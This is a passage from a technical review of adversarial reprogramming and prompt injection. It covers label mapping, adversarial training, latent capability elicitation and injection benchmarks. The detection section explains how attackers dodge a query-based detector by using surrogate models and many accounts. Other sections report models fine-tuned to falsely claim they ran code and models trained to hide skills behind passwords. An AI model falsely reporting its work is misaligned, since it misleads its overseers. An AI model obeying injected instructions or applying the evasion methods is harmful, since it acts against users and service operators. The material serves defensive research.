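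The benefit of frequency-based mapping over random mapping depends heavily on the number of classes. For 37 breeds of cats and dogs, it raised accuracy from 9.3% to 62.9%. ImageNet has labels for many of these breeds, and random mapping doesn't use them. For house numbers, which have ten classes, accuracy barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.1%. A program can apparently learn to match ten classes to ten arbitrary labels fairly well, but this gets much harder with dozens or hundreds of classes.

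This partly supports Zheng and colleagues' view that remapping would have made little difference in their experiments, because all their target tasks had ten classes. Their source models trained on digits also had only ten labels, which left no spare labels for a many-to-one mapping.

Updating the mapping during training matters most when the target images look unlike the source images. On house numbers, the Bayesian method reached 64.6% with weights calculated once and 74.5% with weights recalculated after each pass. On pets, it improved only from 68.1% to 69.8%.

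### When the output layer does the task itself

A trained output layer usually gives the highest accuracy, but it can solve the task without any program. Jin and colleagues separated the layer's effect from the program's in their 2025 experiments on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives accuracy for three source models. In the runs without a trained layer, they used a fixed frequency-based label mapping.

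| Source model | Neither | Program only | Layer only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16-P | 36.1 | 41.8 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| Swin-B | 80.6 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 68.3 |

For the vision transformer ViT-B/16-P, adding the program to the layer raises accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 82.8% to 84.4%. The program's effect without the layer is also smaller than the raw score suggests, because the source model already gets 36.1% with no program.

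The usual way of counting adjustable values also hides this. The program for ViT-B/16-P has about 5,000 values, but the full method has 159,000, nearly all in the output layer. This layer replaces the model's final layer and reads its internal features, so an outsider who receives only labels or probabilities from the model couldn't use it. Many recent methods, including *Beyond Low-Rank* (2026), still train such a layer alongside the program.

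A trained layer also affects comparisons of model size. In the 2026 texture experiments, the method that gained most from ResNet-50 combined one program with a trained output layer, and improved from 54.7% to 65.5%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a linear layer without a program improved from 60.0% to 67.6% on the same textures. Much of the apparent gain in reprogrammability could therefore come from features that the layer can use directly.

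The fair measure of a program's contribution is the difference in accuracy with and without it, using the same output map and images of the same size. This difference is sometimes large. On images of house numbers, Chen and colleagues' frames with iterative label mapping reached 75.2% on ResNet-18, compared with 65.0% for a trained layer alone. On the much larger ResNeXt-101, the frames reached 81.4% and the layer alone 51.0%.

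## Does adversarial training prevent reprogramming?

Adversarial training doesn't prevent reprogramming, but it can make programs much less accurate. In 2018, an adversarially trained Inception V3 was about as easy to reprogram for MNIST digits as the ordinary version. In a later experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, switching to an adversarially trained network cut accuracy from 68.5% to 35.7% with a frame and random labels. With enlarged images and a trained output layer, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 92.0%. Nobody seems to have tested adversarial training against nearly invisible programs, where it should help most.

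### What adversarial training covers

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each training image, not on the image itself. It chooses the weights θ to minimise the average, over training images x with correct labels y, of

max loss(x + γ, y; θ), where no entry of γ is larger than ε

Here γ is a change to the image, and the budget ε is the most it may change any colour value. An inner loop searches for a harmful γ, then the optimiser adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. A common budget for ImageNet is 4/255, or 4 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values.

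If adversarial training works, the network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of one like those it trained on. A reprogramming frame is outside this region for two reasons. Its colour values start in the middle of the range and can move to either end, a distance of about 127 steps, or 32 times the budget. A digit surrounded by a brightly coloured pattern also looks nothing like an ImageNet photograph, and the training does not constrain the network's answers to such pictures. Elsayed and colleagues gave similar reasons for their 2018 result.

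Adversarial training gives only partial protection, even for inputs close to familiar photographs. *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured this protection for several robust (adversarially trained) networks. The best of them, a vision transformer called XCiT-S12, correctly classified 70.6% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy fell to 39.9% under attacks with a budget of 4/255 and to 14.3% with a budget of 8/255. The ordinary version correctly classified 82.0% of the unaltered photographs and none of the attacked ones.

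### The 2018 test

The adversarially trained Inception V3 reached 97.52% accuracy on reprogrammed MNIST, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary one, a difference of one digit in a test set of 10,000.

This result shows only that adversarial training doesn't always block reprogramming. The experiment tested one network on one easy task, on which even a linear classifier does well. The program could also use the full range of pixel values. Elsayed and colleagues didn't report results for this network on counting or CIFAR-10, where an effect of adversarial training might have been easier to detect.

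The two programs were also trained differently. The program for the adversarially trained network was trained for 100,000 steps instead of 60,000, or about 500 passes through the digits instead of 400, with a weaker penalty on large values. The near-tie therefore doesn't prove that the networks were equally easy to reprogram.

The network may not have been very robust either. Its ImageNet accuracy was 77.6%, almost the same as the ordinary version's 78%. Strong adversarial training usually lowers accuracy by more than that. For example, the robust ResNet-50 that Zhou and colleagues used scored 60.5% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one.

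### Can a robust network be reprogrammed?

Zhou and colleagues reprogrammed ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and XCiT-S12 to classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. Their programs were either frames or overlays (patterns added to images that had been enlarged to fill the input).

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for XCiT-S12. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that the reprogrammed network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still gets right when an attacker alters each image within a budget of 4/255, using 20 gradient steps.

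| Program and label mapping | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, robust | Robust network, clean | Robust network, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frame, random labels | 68.5 | 0.1 | 35.7 | 19.6 |
| Frame, iterative labels | 73.0 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 20.8 |
| Frame, trained layer | 80.7 | 0.1 | 67.7 | 31.8 |
| Overlay, random labels | 70.1 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 4.0 |
| Overlay, iterative labels | 88.0 | 0.1 | 71.7 | 23.4 |
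| Overlay, trained layer | 93.8 | 12.1 | 92.0 | 38.5 |

Clean accuracy is the relevant measure of whether someone can reprogram the network. With the frame and random labels, the setup closest to the 2018 method, the robust network did much worse than the ordinary one but still far better than guessing. Reprogramming nearly failed on tasks with more classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 22.3% with the ordinary network to 2.3% with the robust one, when guessing would give 1%. On traffic signs, it fell from 44.1% to 10.2%.

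With an overlay and a trained output layer, robust networks were only slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, and the robust ResNet-18 did better on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary version (87.2% versus 86.2%). So the robust networks' outputs still contain plenty of information about the target images. But a trained layer can do most of a task without any program, so these scores aren't good evidence that programs work well on robust networks.

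A possible explanation is that a robust network responds less strongly to differences between small pictures in the middle of a frame. Unlike a one-to-one label mapping, a trained layer can amplify weak differences in the output. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The robust networks are also worse at ImageNet, which may account for part of the loss, and the optimiser may have missed better frames.

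An earlier study found the same pattern. *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained programs for robust versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50-2 on eight target tasks. *Exploring Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a vision transformer, ViT-S, and reused the earlier results, so the two papers are effectively one study. With iterative label mapping, clean accuracy on traffic signs was 52.9% for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 17.5% for the robust one. On flowers, it was 77.5% for the ordinary ViT-S and 14.3% for the robust one.

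They recovered some of the lost accuracy by grouping the source labels and using the highest score in each group. This raised the robust ResNet-50's accuracy on pet breeds from 27.2% to 33.7%, which again suggests that the label mapping caused part of the loss.

The programs for ordinary networks looked like random noise, while those for robust networks contained textures and recognisable shapes, including something like a bird. Li and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that the gradients of robust networks highlight features that people can recognise. This suggests that programs for robust networks have to rely more on visible features and less on faint patterns that mean nothing to a person.

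### Is the reprogrammed classifier itself robust?

Someone who reprograms a network for a useful purpose, such as reading traffic signs, may want the reprogrammed network to resist attacks. The attacker in this case is a third party who alters the target images, not the reprogrammer.

Most classifiers in the table that were made by reprogramming an ordinary network have robust accuracies close to zero, even with a frame, where the attacker can alter only the small picture in the middle, about 2% of the input's area. Reprogramming a robust network preserves some of its resistance. The best of the resulting classifiers has a robust accuracy of 38.5%, compared with a clean accuracy of 92.0%. Like the source networks, the reprogrammed ones lose their resistance quickly as the attacker's budget grows. For the robust ResNet-18 with an overlay and a trained layer, doubling the budget cut robust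 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.2% to 5.4%.

The reprogrammer can also use adversarial training on the program and output layer while leaving the source model's weights alone. With an overlay and a trained layer on XCiT-S12, this gave the following CIFAR-10 results:

| Source network | Training of program and layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | ordinary | 93.8 | 12.1 |
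| Ordinary | adversarial | 74.5 | 44.4 |
| Robust | ordinary | 92.0 | 38.5 |
| Robust | adversarial | 89.6 | 57.1 |

Starting from a robust network and using adversarial training again gave the best robust accuracy but slightly reduced clean accuracy. With one-to-one label mappings, the extra training often helped less, probably because there was less to adjust.

Li and colleagues also conclude that programs inherit robustness, but they attack only images that the reprogrammed network classifies correctly before the attack. For the robust ResNet-18 with random labels on CIFAR-100, they report an adversarial accuracy of 75.1%, but the clean accuracy is only 3.5%. Multiplying the two shows that the network withstands the attack on about 2.7% of all images. For satellite images on the robust ResNet-50 with iterative labels, the same calculation gives 27.5%, a stronger result. Their attack takes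 only one gradient step, so it is weaker than the 20-step attack at the same budget, and they don't report its budget.

Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reprogrammed classifier's error rate under attack. The bound is the sum of four terms, the first of which is at least as large as the source model's error rate under attack on its own task. For the robust XCiT-S12, that term is at least 60%, but the best reprogrammed version had a measured error of 43% on CIFAR-10. The bound is consistent with the idea that robust source models help, but it is too loose to predict by how much.

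### Does robustness stop nearly invisible programs?

The budgets in these experiments limit only the changes an attacker makes to the target images, so the program could be as conspicuous as the reprogrammer liked. There is a simple argument that robustness should make a difference when the program is faint.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and changing every value by at most ε changes the gap between any two labels' scores by at most Kε. A smaller K means a smoother network. Suppose also that, with a blank frame, the network labels every digit "tench", with a score at least 1 point higher than any other label's.

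In a smooth network with K = 10, a program limited to 4/255 can change a gap by at most 10 × 4/255 ≈ 0.16. That is less than 1, so the network still labels every digit "tench" and does no better than guessing. A visible frame can change its pixels by 0.5, so it could change a gap by up to 5 points. The bound then no longer rules out reprogramming, though it doesn't guarantee that a good frame exists. In a less smooth network with K = 100, even the faint program could change a gap by 1.6 points, which is enough to change the label.

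The linear estimate from Zheng and colleagues has the same form. If no program value exceeds ε, the estimated fall in the average loss is at most ε‖g‖₁, where g is the average gradient. In the earlier example, the estimated fall was 14.8 for a full-strength frame, but it is only about 0.5 for a program limited to 4/255 of the pixel range. Smaller gradients would reduce the estimate further.

Adversarial training encourages smoothness near the training photographs but doesn't guarantee it for a digit on a blank background. The reprogrammed classifiers are partially robust, which suggests that some of the smoothness extends to unfamiliar pictures.

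Adversarial training should matter most for the version in which Elsayed and colleagues hid both the digit and the program in an ordinary photograph. The photograph resembles the training images and the total change is small, which is the case adversarial training covers. If the network's answer stayed the same for every change within the perturbation budget, every hidden digit would get the same label and reprogramming would fail.

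Real robust networks aren't that stable. At 4/255, attacks fooled the robust XCiT-S12 on about 44% of the photographs it otherwise got right, and a reprogrammer could pick a photograph whose label is easy to change. But changes that small would have to produce ten different labels, with each digit getting the right one, which is much harder than causing a single mistake. The 2018 experiments with faint and hidden programs used only the ordinary Inception V3, so we don't yet know how well robust networks would resist such programs.

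### Detecting the search for a program

A service can also try to detect reprogramming while it is happening. Someone without access to the weights can't compute gradients directly, but can estimate them by sending the service many slightly different versions of an image and comparing the outputs. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, tested a detector that looks for these runs of similar queries.

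The detector converts each query into a list of 256 numbers and stores it. If a new query is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours from the same account, the service blocks the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag about 0.1% of ordinary queries. They cleared the stored lists after each detection, as if the attacker had opened a new account, so at most one detection is possible for every 51 queries.

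The detector made 83 to 97% of the possible detections when the target tasks were classifying eye scans and skin lesions. In one case, an attacker who sent 51,480 queries to AlexNet would have lost 980 accounts. Attackers can send fewer queries and lose fewer accounts by first training the program on a different network that they control. Starting from a program trained on ResNet-50, the attacker needed only 8,580 queries and lost 148 accounts, and the final program was slightly more accurate. Across all tests of this shortcut, the detector made 68 to 89% of the possible detections.

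Zheng and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the detector and try to avoid it, for example by spreading similar queries across many accounts. The detector also doesn't change the network, so someone who has a copy of the weights can train a program without querying the service, and the network will respond to the finished program as it would without the detector.

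## Does general capability make a model easier to hijack?

More capable models have more abilities for an attacker to exploit, but recent tests don't show that they are easier to hijack. Tiny changes can bring out skills that a language model learned in training, which supports the idea that programs redirect existing abilities. Whether a model follows an attacker's instructions is a separate question. In a large competition between attackers and 13 leading models, capability and resistance to attack were only weakly correlated.

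### Two explanations of reprogramming

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that trained networks were easier to reprogram than random ones. They took their results as a sign that "dynamical reuse of neural circuits" should be practical. They also noted that image networks develop similar filters in their early layers even when trained on different data for different purposes.

In its strongest form, the idea is that training fills a network with useful parts, and most new tasks need the same parts in a different arrangement. The program then only has to select a solution rather than contain one, so it can be small and fairly easy to find. The more a model has learned, the more a program should be able to do with it.

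The rival explanation is that people can steer any large nonlinear system, whether or not it has learned anything. Elsayed and colleagues compared reprogramming to "weird machines", a class of exploits in which crafted inputs make a computer run code of the attacker's choice. The software never learned to do this, but it contains enough operations for an attacker to combine. The researchers added that an attacker might need very few operations. If inputs could make a recurrent network add one to a counter, subtract one, and shift its attention when the counter reaches zero, the attacker could combine these into all sorts of computations.

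Engineers have long used random networks this way. In reservoir computing, they feed data through a frozen random network and train only a simple readout. Hsu and Lai describe their random transformer as a reservoir that they control through its input. If this explanation is right, training helps mainly by leaving the weights at a convenient scale, and size and architecture should matter more than how capable the model is.

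Both explanations could be partly true, since a trained network is also a large nonlinear system. Three questions help separate them: whether a working program exists, whether an attacker can find it easily, and whether the programmed model does better than a small classifier the attacker could train on the same examples.

### Random networks mostly answer the first question

Englert and Lazić reprogrammed random image networks to classify digits, which shows that a network can be reprogrammed without having been trained. Most of these networks, however, were slightly less accurate than a linear classifier.

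Hsu and Lai's abstract calls pretraining "optional", which is true in the sense that a suitable prompt exists without it. But their prompt contains the task's labelled examples, and an attacker who has those doesn't need the transformer to do the task.

The untrained transformer that Genewein and colleagues reprogrammed is harder to dismiss, because its prompt had only six vectors. In one test, every sequence came from a new coin with an unknown bias, so the network had to estimate the bias as the flips came in. The best possible prediction after h heads in n flips is

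Pr(heads) = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

and the prompted network came close to it. The prompt can't have contained a list of answers, so the random weights must have contributed something like counting. Still, the prompt had 768 adjustable numbers and the researchers trained it on 256,000 sequences, all to approximate a formula with no adjustable numbers. An untrained LSTM hardly responded to the same treatment, so being large and nonlinear isn't enough on its own.

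The trained image classifiers of 2018 did better on the first two questions but not clearly on the third. When reprogrammed, they classified CIFAR-10 images about as accurately as typical fully connected networks. On MNIST, none of them matched a small convolutional network trained from scratch, which gets about 99% of digits right. The attacker's advantage was that most of the computation ran on somebody else's computer.

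### Thirteen numbers and a maths test

Language models provide much better evidence for reuse. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a model's mathematics by training just 13 numbers. Their method changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Only the numbers v are trainable, and many layers can share them. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote solutions and training favoured those with the right final answer.

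The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

| Model size | No extra training | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 numbers | All weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion weights | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| 3 billion weights | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |

With the larger model, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion. With the smaller one, training 16 numbers produced less than a third. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance.

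Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. Those 26 bytes are all that training adds to the model, however much data it uses, and a method for solving competition problems couldn't fit in them. So nearly all of the ability must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues didn't test an untrained model as a control, but 13 numbers could hardly make random weights produce English, let alone do maths.

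Their best-known figure, the 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is less reliable. Their own results table lists that model at 88.2% before training and 91.8% after. It lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the lower starting point may be a mix-up, or it may come from a different test set-up. The six-benchmark average is more reliable, although its scores for no training and full training come from an earlier paper.

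Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, which suggests that a model's earlier training matters. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen similar problems in its training data. Supervised training on written solutions also worked much less well than reinforcement learning, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers. The researchers argue that a model imitating a solution has to learn its wording and style as well as the maths, which takes more capacity.

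*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result from training randomly chosen subsets of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

All of these experiments change the weights, which a reprogrammer can't do, so they are evidence about what the model contains and only indirect evidence about what an input can make it do.

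### Pretraining on a variety of tasks

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) did include an untrained control. They added small random changes to all of a model's weights and counted how often its score on a task improved by a given margin. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, larger models improved more often. Most of the changes that helped with one task hurt performance on others.

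To find out why, they trained a small network to continue curves and made 1,000 random changes to its weights. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect on the curves it drew. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new test line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, and the changes added little variety.

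So the abilities a trained network can gain through small changes to its weights seem to depend on how varied its training was. This fits the image experiments, in which AlexNet was far easier to reprogram after training on ImageNet photographs than after training on digits.

Gan and Isola acknowledge that some of the improvement in the language models came from formatting. A model that works out the right number but writes it in a format the grader rejects will score much higher after a trivial change. In reprogramming terms, that change improves the output map. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge may already be there and that training may mostly change the style, for example by making the answers longer. On this view, the models still have latent capability, but a jump in score may exaggerate how much reasoning has been brought out.

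### Does the same cue work after different training?

The most direct test of reuse is to change what the network learned while keeping the network and the cue the same. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) did this with Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data is public.

They made every answer start with the same two tokens, a full stop with a blank line and then the word "Okay", without changing the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The cue resembles a program in that the same two tokens worked for the whole test, but it comes at the start of the answer rather than in the input.

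Finding the cue also took little compute. The researchers took 20 openings that the model was already likely to use, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with every opening, and picked the opening whose answers agreed with one another most. This required 9,600 answers but no gradients or answer key. Longer answers don't fully explain the improvement, because some other openings made the answers about twice as long as "Okay" did but scored lower than using no cue.

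They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of training and repeated that stage. The starting weights, the order of the data and the random seed were the same as in a control run on the original data. With "Chicken" as the cue, the control model got 2.4% of the problems right, and in one case it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data got 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay". (Both runs were shorter than the original training, so the scores are lower.)

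The same trick worked with an instruction in the input. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, adding "Think duck duck goose" to the prompt gave 17% accuracy, compared with 15% for "Think step by step" and 6% for the control.

The same words work in one copy of the network and fail in the other, which would be hard to explain if large nonlinear systems were steerable regardless of what they had learned. The experiment doesn't rule out that a soft prompt could steer both copies, but the effect of a short prompt made of real words depends on what the model learned to associate with those words. Learned associations also vary between models, and the researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

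Reinforcement learning apparently had much the same effect as the cue. It raised the probability that Olmo would start its answer this way from 14% to 65%. After the first two tokens, the trained and untrained versions made similar predictions. Wang, Dravid and colleagues conclude that we should distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do.

### Drawing out a skill or installing one?

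A low score before any intervention doesn't reveal whether a model lacks a skill or just isn't using it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the model has to learn from the training data. Their measure is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_final is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Measured in bits, it is roughly the amount of useful information that training has moved from the data into the model.

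Suppose two models take a yes/no quiz and both score 50%, a loss of 1 bit per question. The first knows the subject but doesn't know whether "A" or "B" stands for "yes". It can learn this from one example, after which its loss drops to zero, so its EDL is 1 bit. The second has to learn the subject. If its loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 examples, its EDL is about 500 bits. If the correct answers were chosen by coin flip, neither model could improve on new questions and the EDL would be about zero. A low EDL is therefore a sign of latent skill only if performance has improved.

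*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and reading comprehension. Bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level of performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

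Nobody seems to have applied the measure to reprogramming, but the same reasoning can help distinguish a program that draws out an existing skill from one that installs a new one. A program that draws out a skill should need few examples and few adjustable values. It should fail on a similar network that never learned the skill, and it should work on inputs very different from its training inputs. Hsu and Lai's prompt seems to install a skill, because it needs more vectors for every increase in accuracy. The 2018 frames are ambiguous. Their more than 260,000 adjustable values could hold a lot of information about the target task, and the untrained controls may have failed because of scale.

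Genewein and colleagues cite experiments by Petrov, Torr and Bibi in which prefix-tuning could elicit skills that a pretrained model had but couldn't teach it new ones. This is what one would expect if prompts mostly select among existing skills. But prompts can also miss skills that are there. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues trained language models to hide certain capabilities unless the input contained a password, then tried to bring out these known capabilities without it. According to an online summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, and prompts with a few examples worked moderately well. Skills that somebody has hidden on purpose may be harder to reach than ones a model simply doesn't use, but the result is still a reason not to treat a failed prompt as proof that a model can't do something.

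### A model can be able but unlikely to do something

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studied tendencies instead of skills. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of three kinds of bad behaviour: falsely claiming to have run code, lashing out at the user, and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered the first behaviour but none that triggered the other two.

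The researchers trained only part of an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Training 5% of the adapter produced 64% as much false reporting about code as training all of it. The figure was 0% for the other two behaviours, although the model learned all three when they trained the whole adapter.

A strong enough intervention can produce a behaviour in nearly any model, so a successful hijacking is, on its own, weak evidence of what the model was inclined to do. A weak intervention with a control is more informative, but not foolproof. In a related test, five smaller models each had a different hidden behaviour, and the one trained to leave tasks unfinished relearned that behaviour no faster than the others did.

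### When the program is a sentence

Elsayed and colleagues worried in 2018 that attackers might turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots. Today's assistants follow written instructions, so the "program" can be an ordinary sentence. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

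An injection succeeds only if the model follows the hidden instruction and manages to carry it out:

Pr(success) = Pr(obeys) × Pr(completes the task, if it obeys)

General capability raises the second factor but could raise or lower the first. A more capable model may be better at following instructions of every kind, but it may also be better at recognising that it shouldn't follow instructions from a web page. Developers can also train a model to ignore such instructions.

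Most published attack success rates combine how often a model obeys injected instructions with how often it can carry them out. A hypothetical weak model that obeys half of all injected instructions but can complete only 10% of those it obeys has an attack success rate of 5%. A strong model that obeys 5% and completes 90% of those has a rate of 4.5%. If the strong model's safety training failed and it obeyed half the time, its rate would rise to 45%.

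*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reports tests from 2022, gives the extreme example of a model that has only learned to translate. Such a model is unlikely to fall for an injection because it can't do anything else.

### What the injection tests found

In those 2022 tests, attacks hijacked GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion parameters) 24.28% of the time and GPT-2 (1.5 billion) 7.85% of the time. The paper interprets this as a link between capability and vulnerability that still holds for modern models. But the comparison covers only two models, and GPT-2 may have been safer only because it was bad at following any instruction. Fine-tuning against injection also brought the success rate close to zero for three smaller GPT-3 models, so size doesn't determine a model's tendency to obey injected instructions.

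The largest recent test doesn't support a strong link between capability and vulnerability to hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. The models worked as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Every model was hijacked at least once, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though both were among the most capable models of 2025.

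Capability may still matter despite the weak correlation in the competition. All 13 models were highly capable, and a relationship that is obvious between GPT-2 and GPT-3 can disappear among models this capable. The models also came from companies with different safety training. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found that models from the same provider generally had similar success rates, as you would expect if a company's training methods and defences mattered more than each model's capability.

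A low success rate per attempt can also give a false sense of security. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and reuse what works.

Success rates from different tests are hard to compare. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed rules did. That difference of 4.2 percentage points is larger than the success rate in the competition. Success also varied substantially from task to task, so the choice of tasks could easily change which model looks safest.

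A cleaner test would compare models of several sizes from one family, all with the same safety training, and measure separately how often each starts to follow the hijacking instructions and how often it completes the task. It would also help to test the same models before safety training. If the larger models obeyed more often before safety training and less often afterward, both the 2022 pattern and the competition result would make sense.

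### How far the comparison with image classifiers goes

Some of the theory carries over directly. In both cases the model receives the data and the program through the same channel. A sentence such as "translate the following text" acts as an input map that adds the same words to every text. Soft prompts connect the two cases, both because an optimiser can train them much as it trains an image frame and because their mathematical limits also apply to sentences.

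Nobody trained an ImageNet classifier to accept programs, so an attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to make it count squares. This is why the comparison with weird machines is apt. Developers deliberately train language models to follow written instructions, and a successful injection uses that intended ability on behalf of the wrong person. It is therefore much less puzzling that an input can change a language model's task, and the difficulty is getting the model to identify whose instructions it should follow.

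Reprogramming and injection attackers also have different goals. In the 2018 reprogramming attack, the attacker submits their own images and wants correct answers to thousands of them, at someone else's expense. Someone who wants free work from a general-purpose assistant can usually get it by asking. An injection attacker writes text that reaches the model through another person's task, and may need only one harmful action. High reprogramming accuracy therefore doesn't predict high injection success, or vice versa.

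For the same reason, proofs that random networks have good programs can't show whether an assistant will obey a malicious email. The email must be ordinary text and must work on a model trained to resist such attacks.
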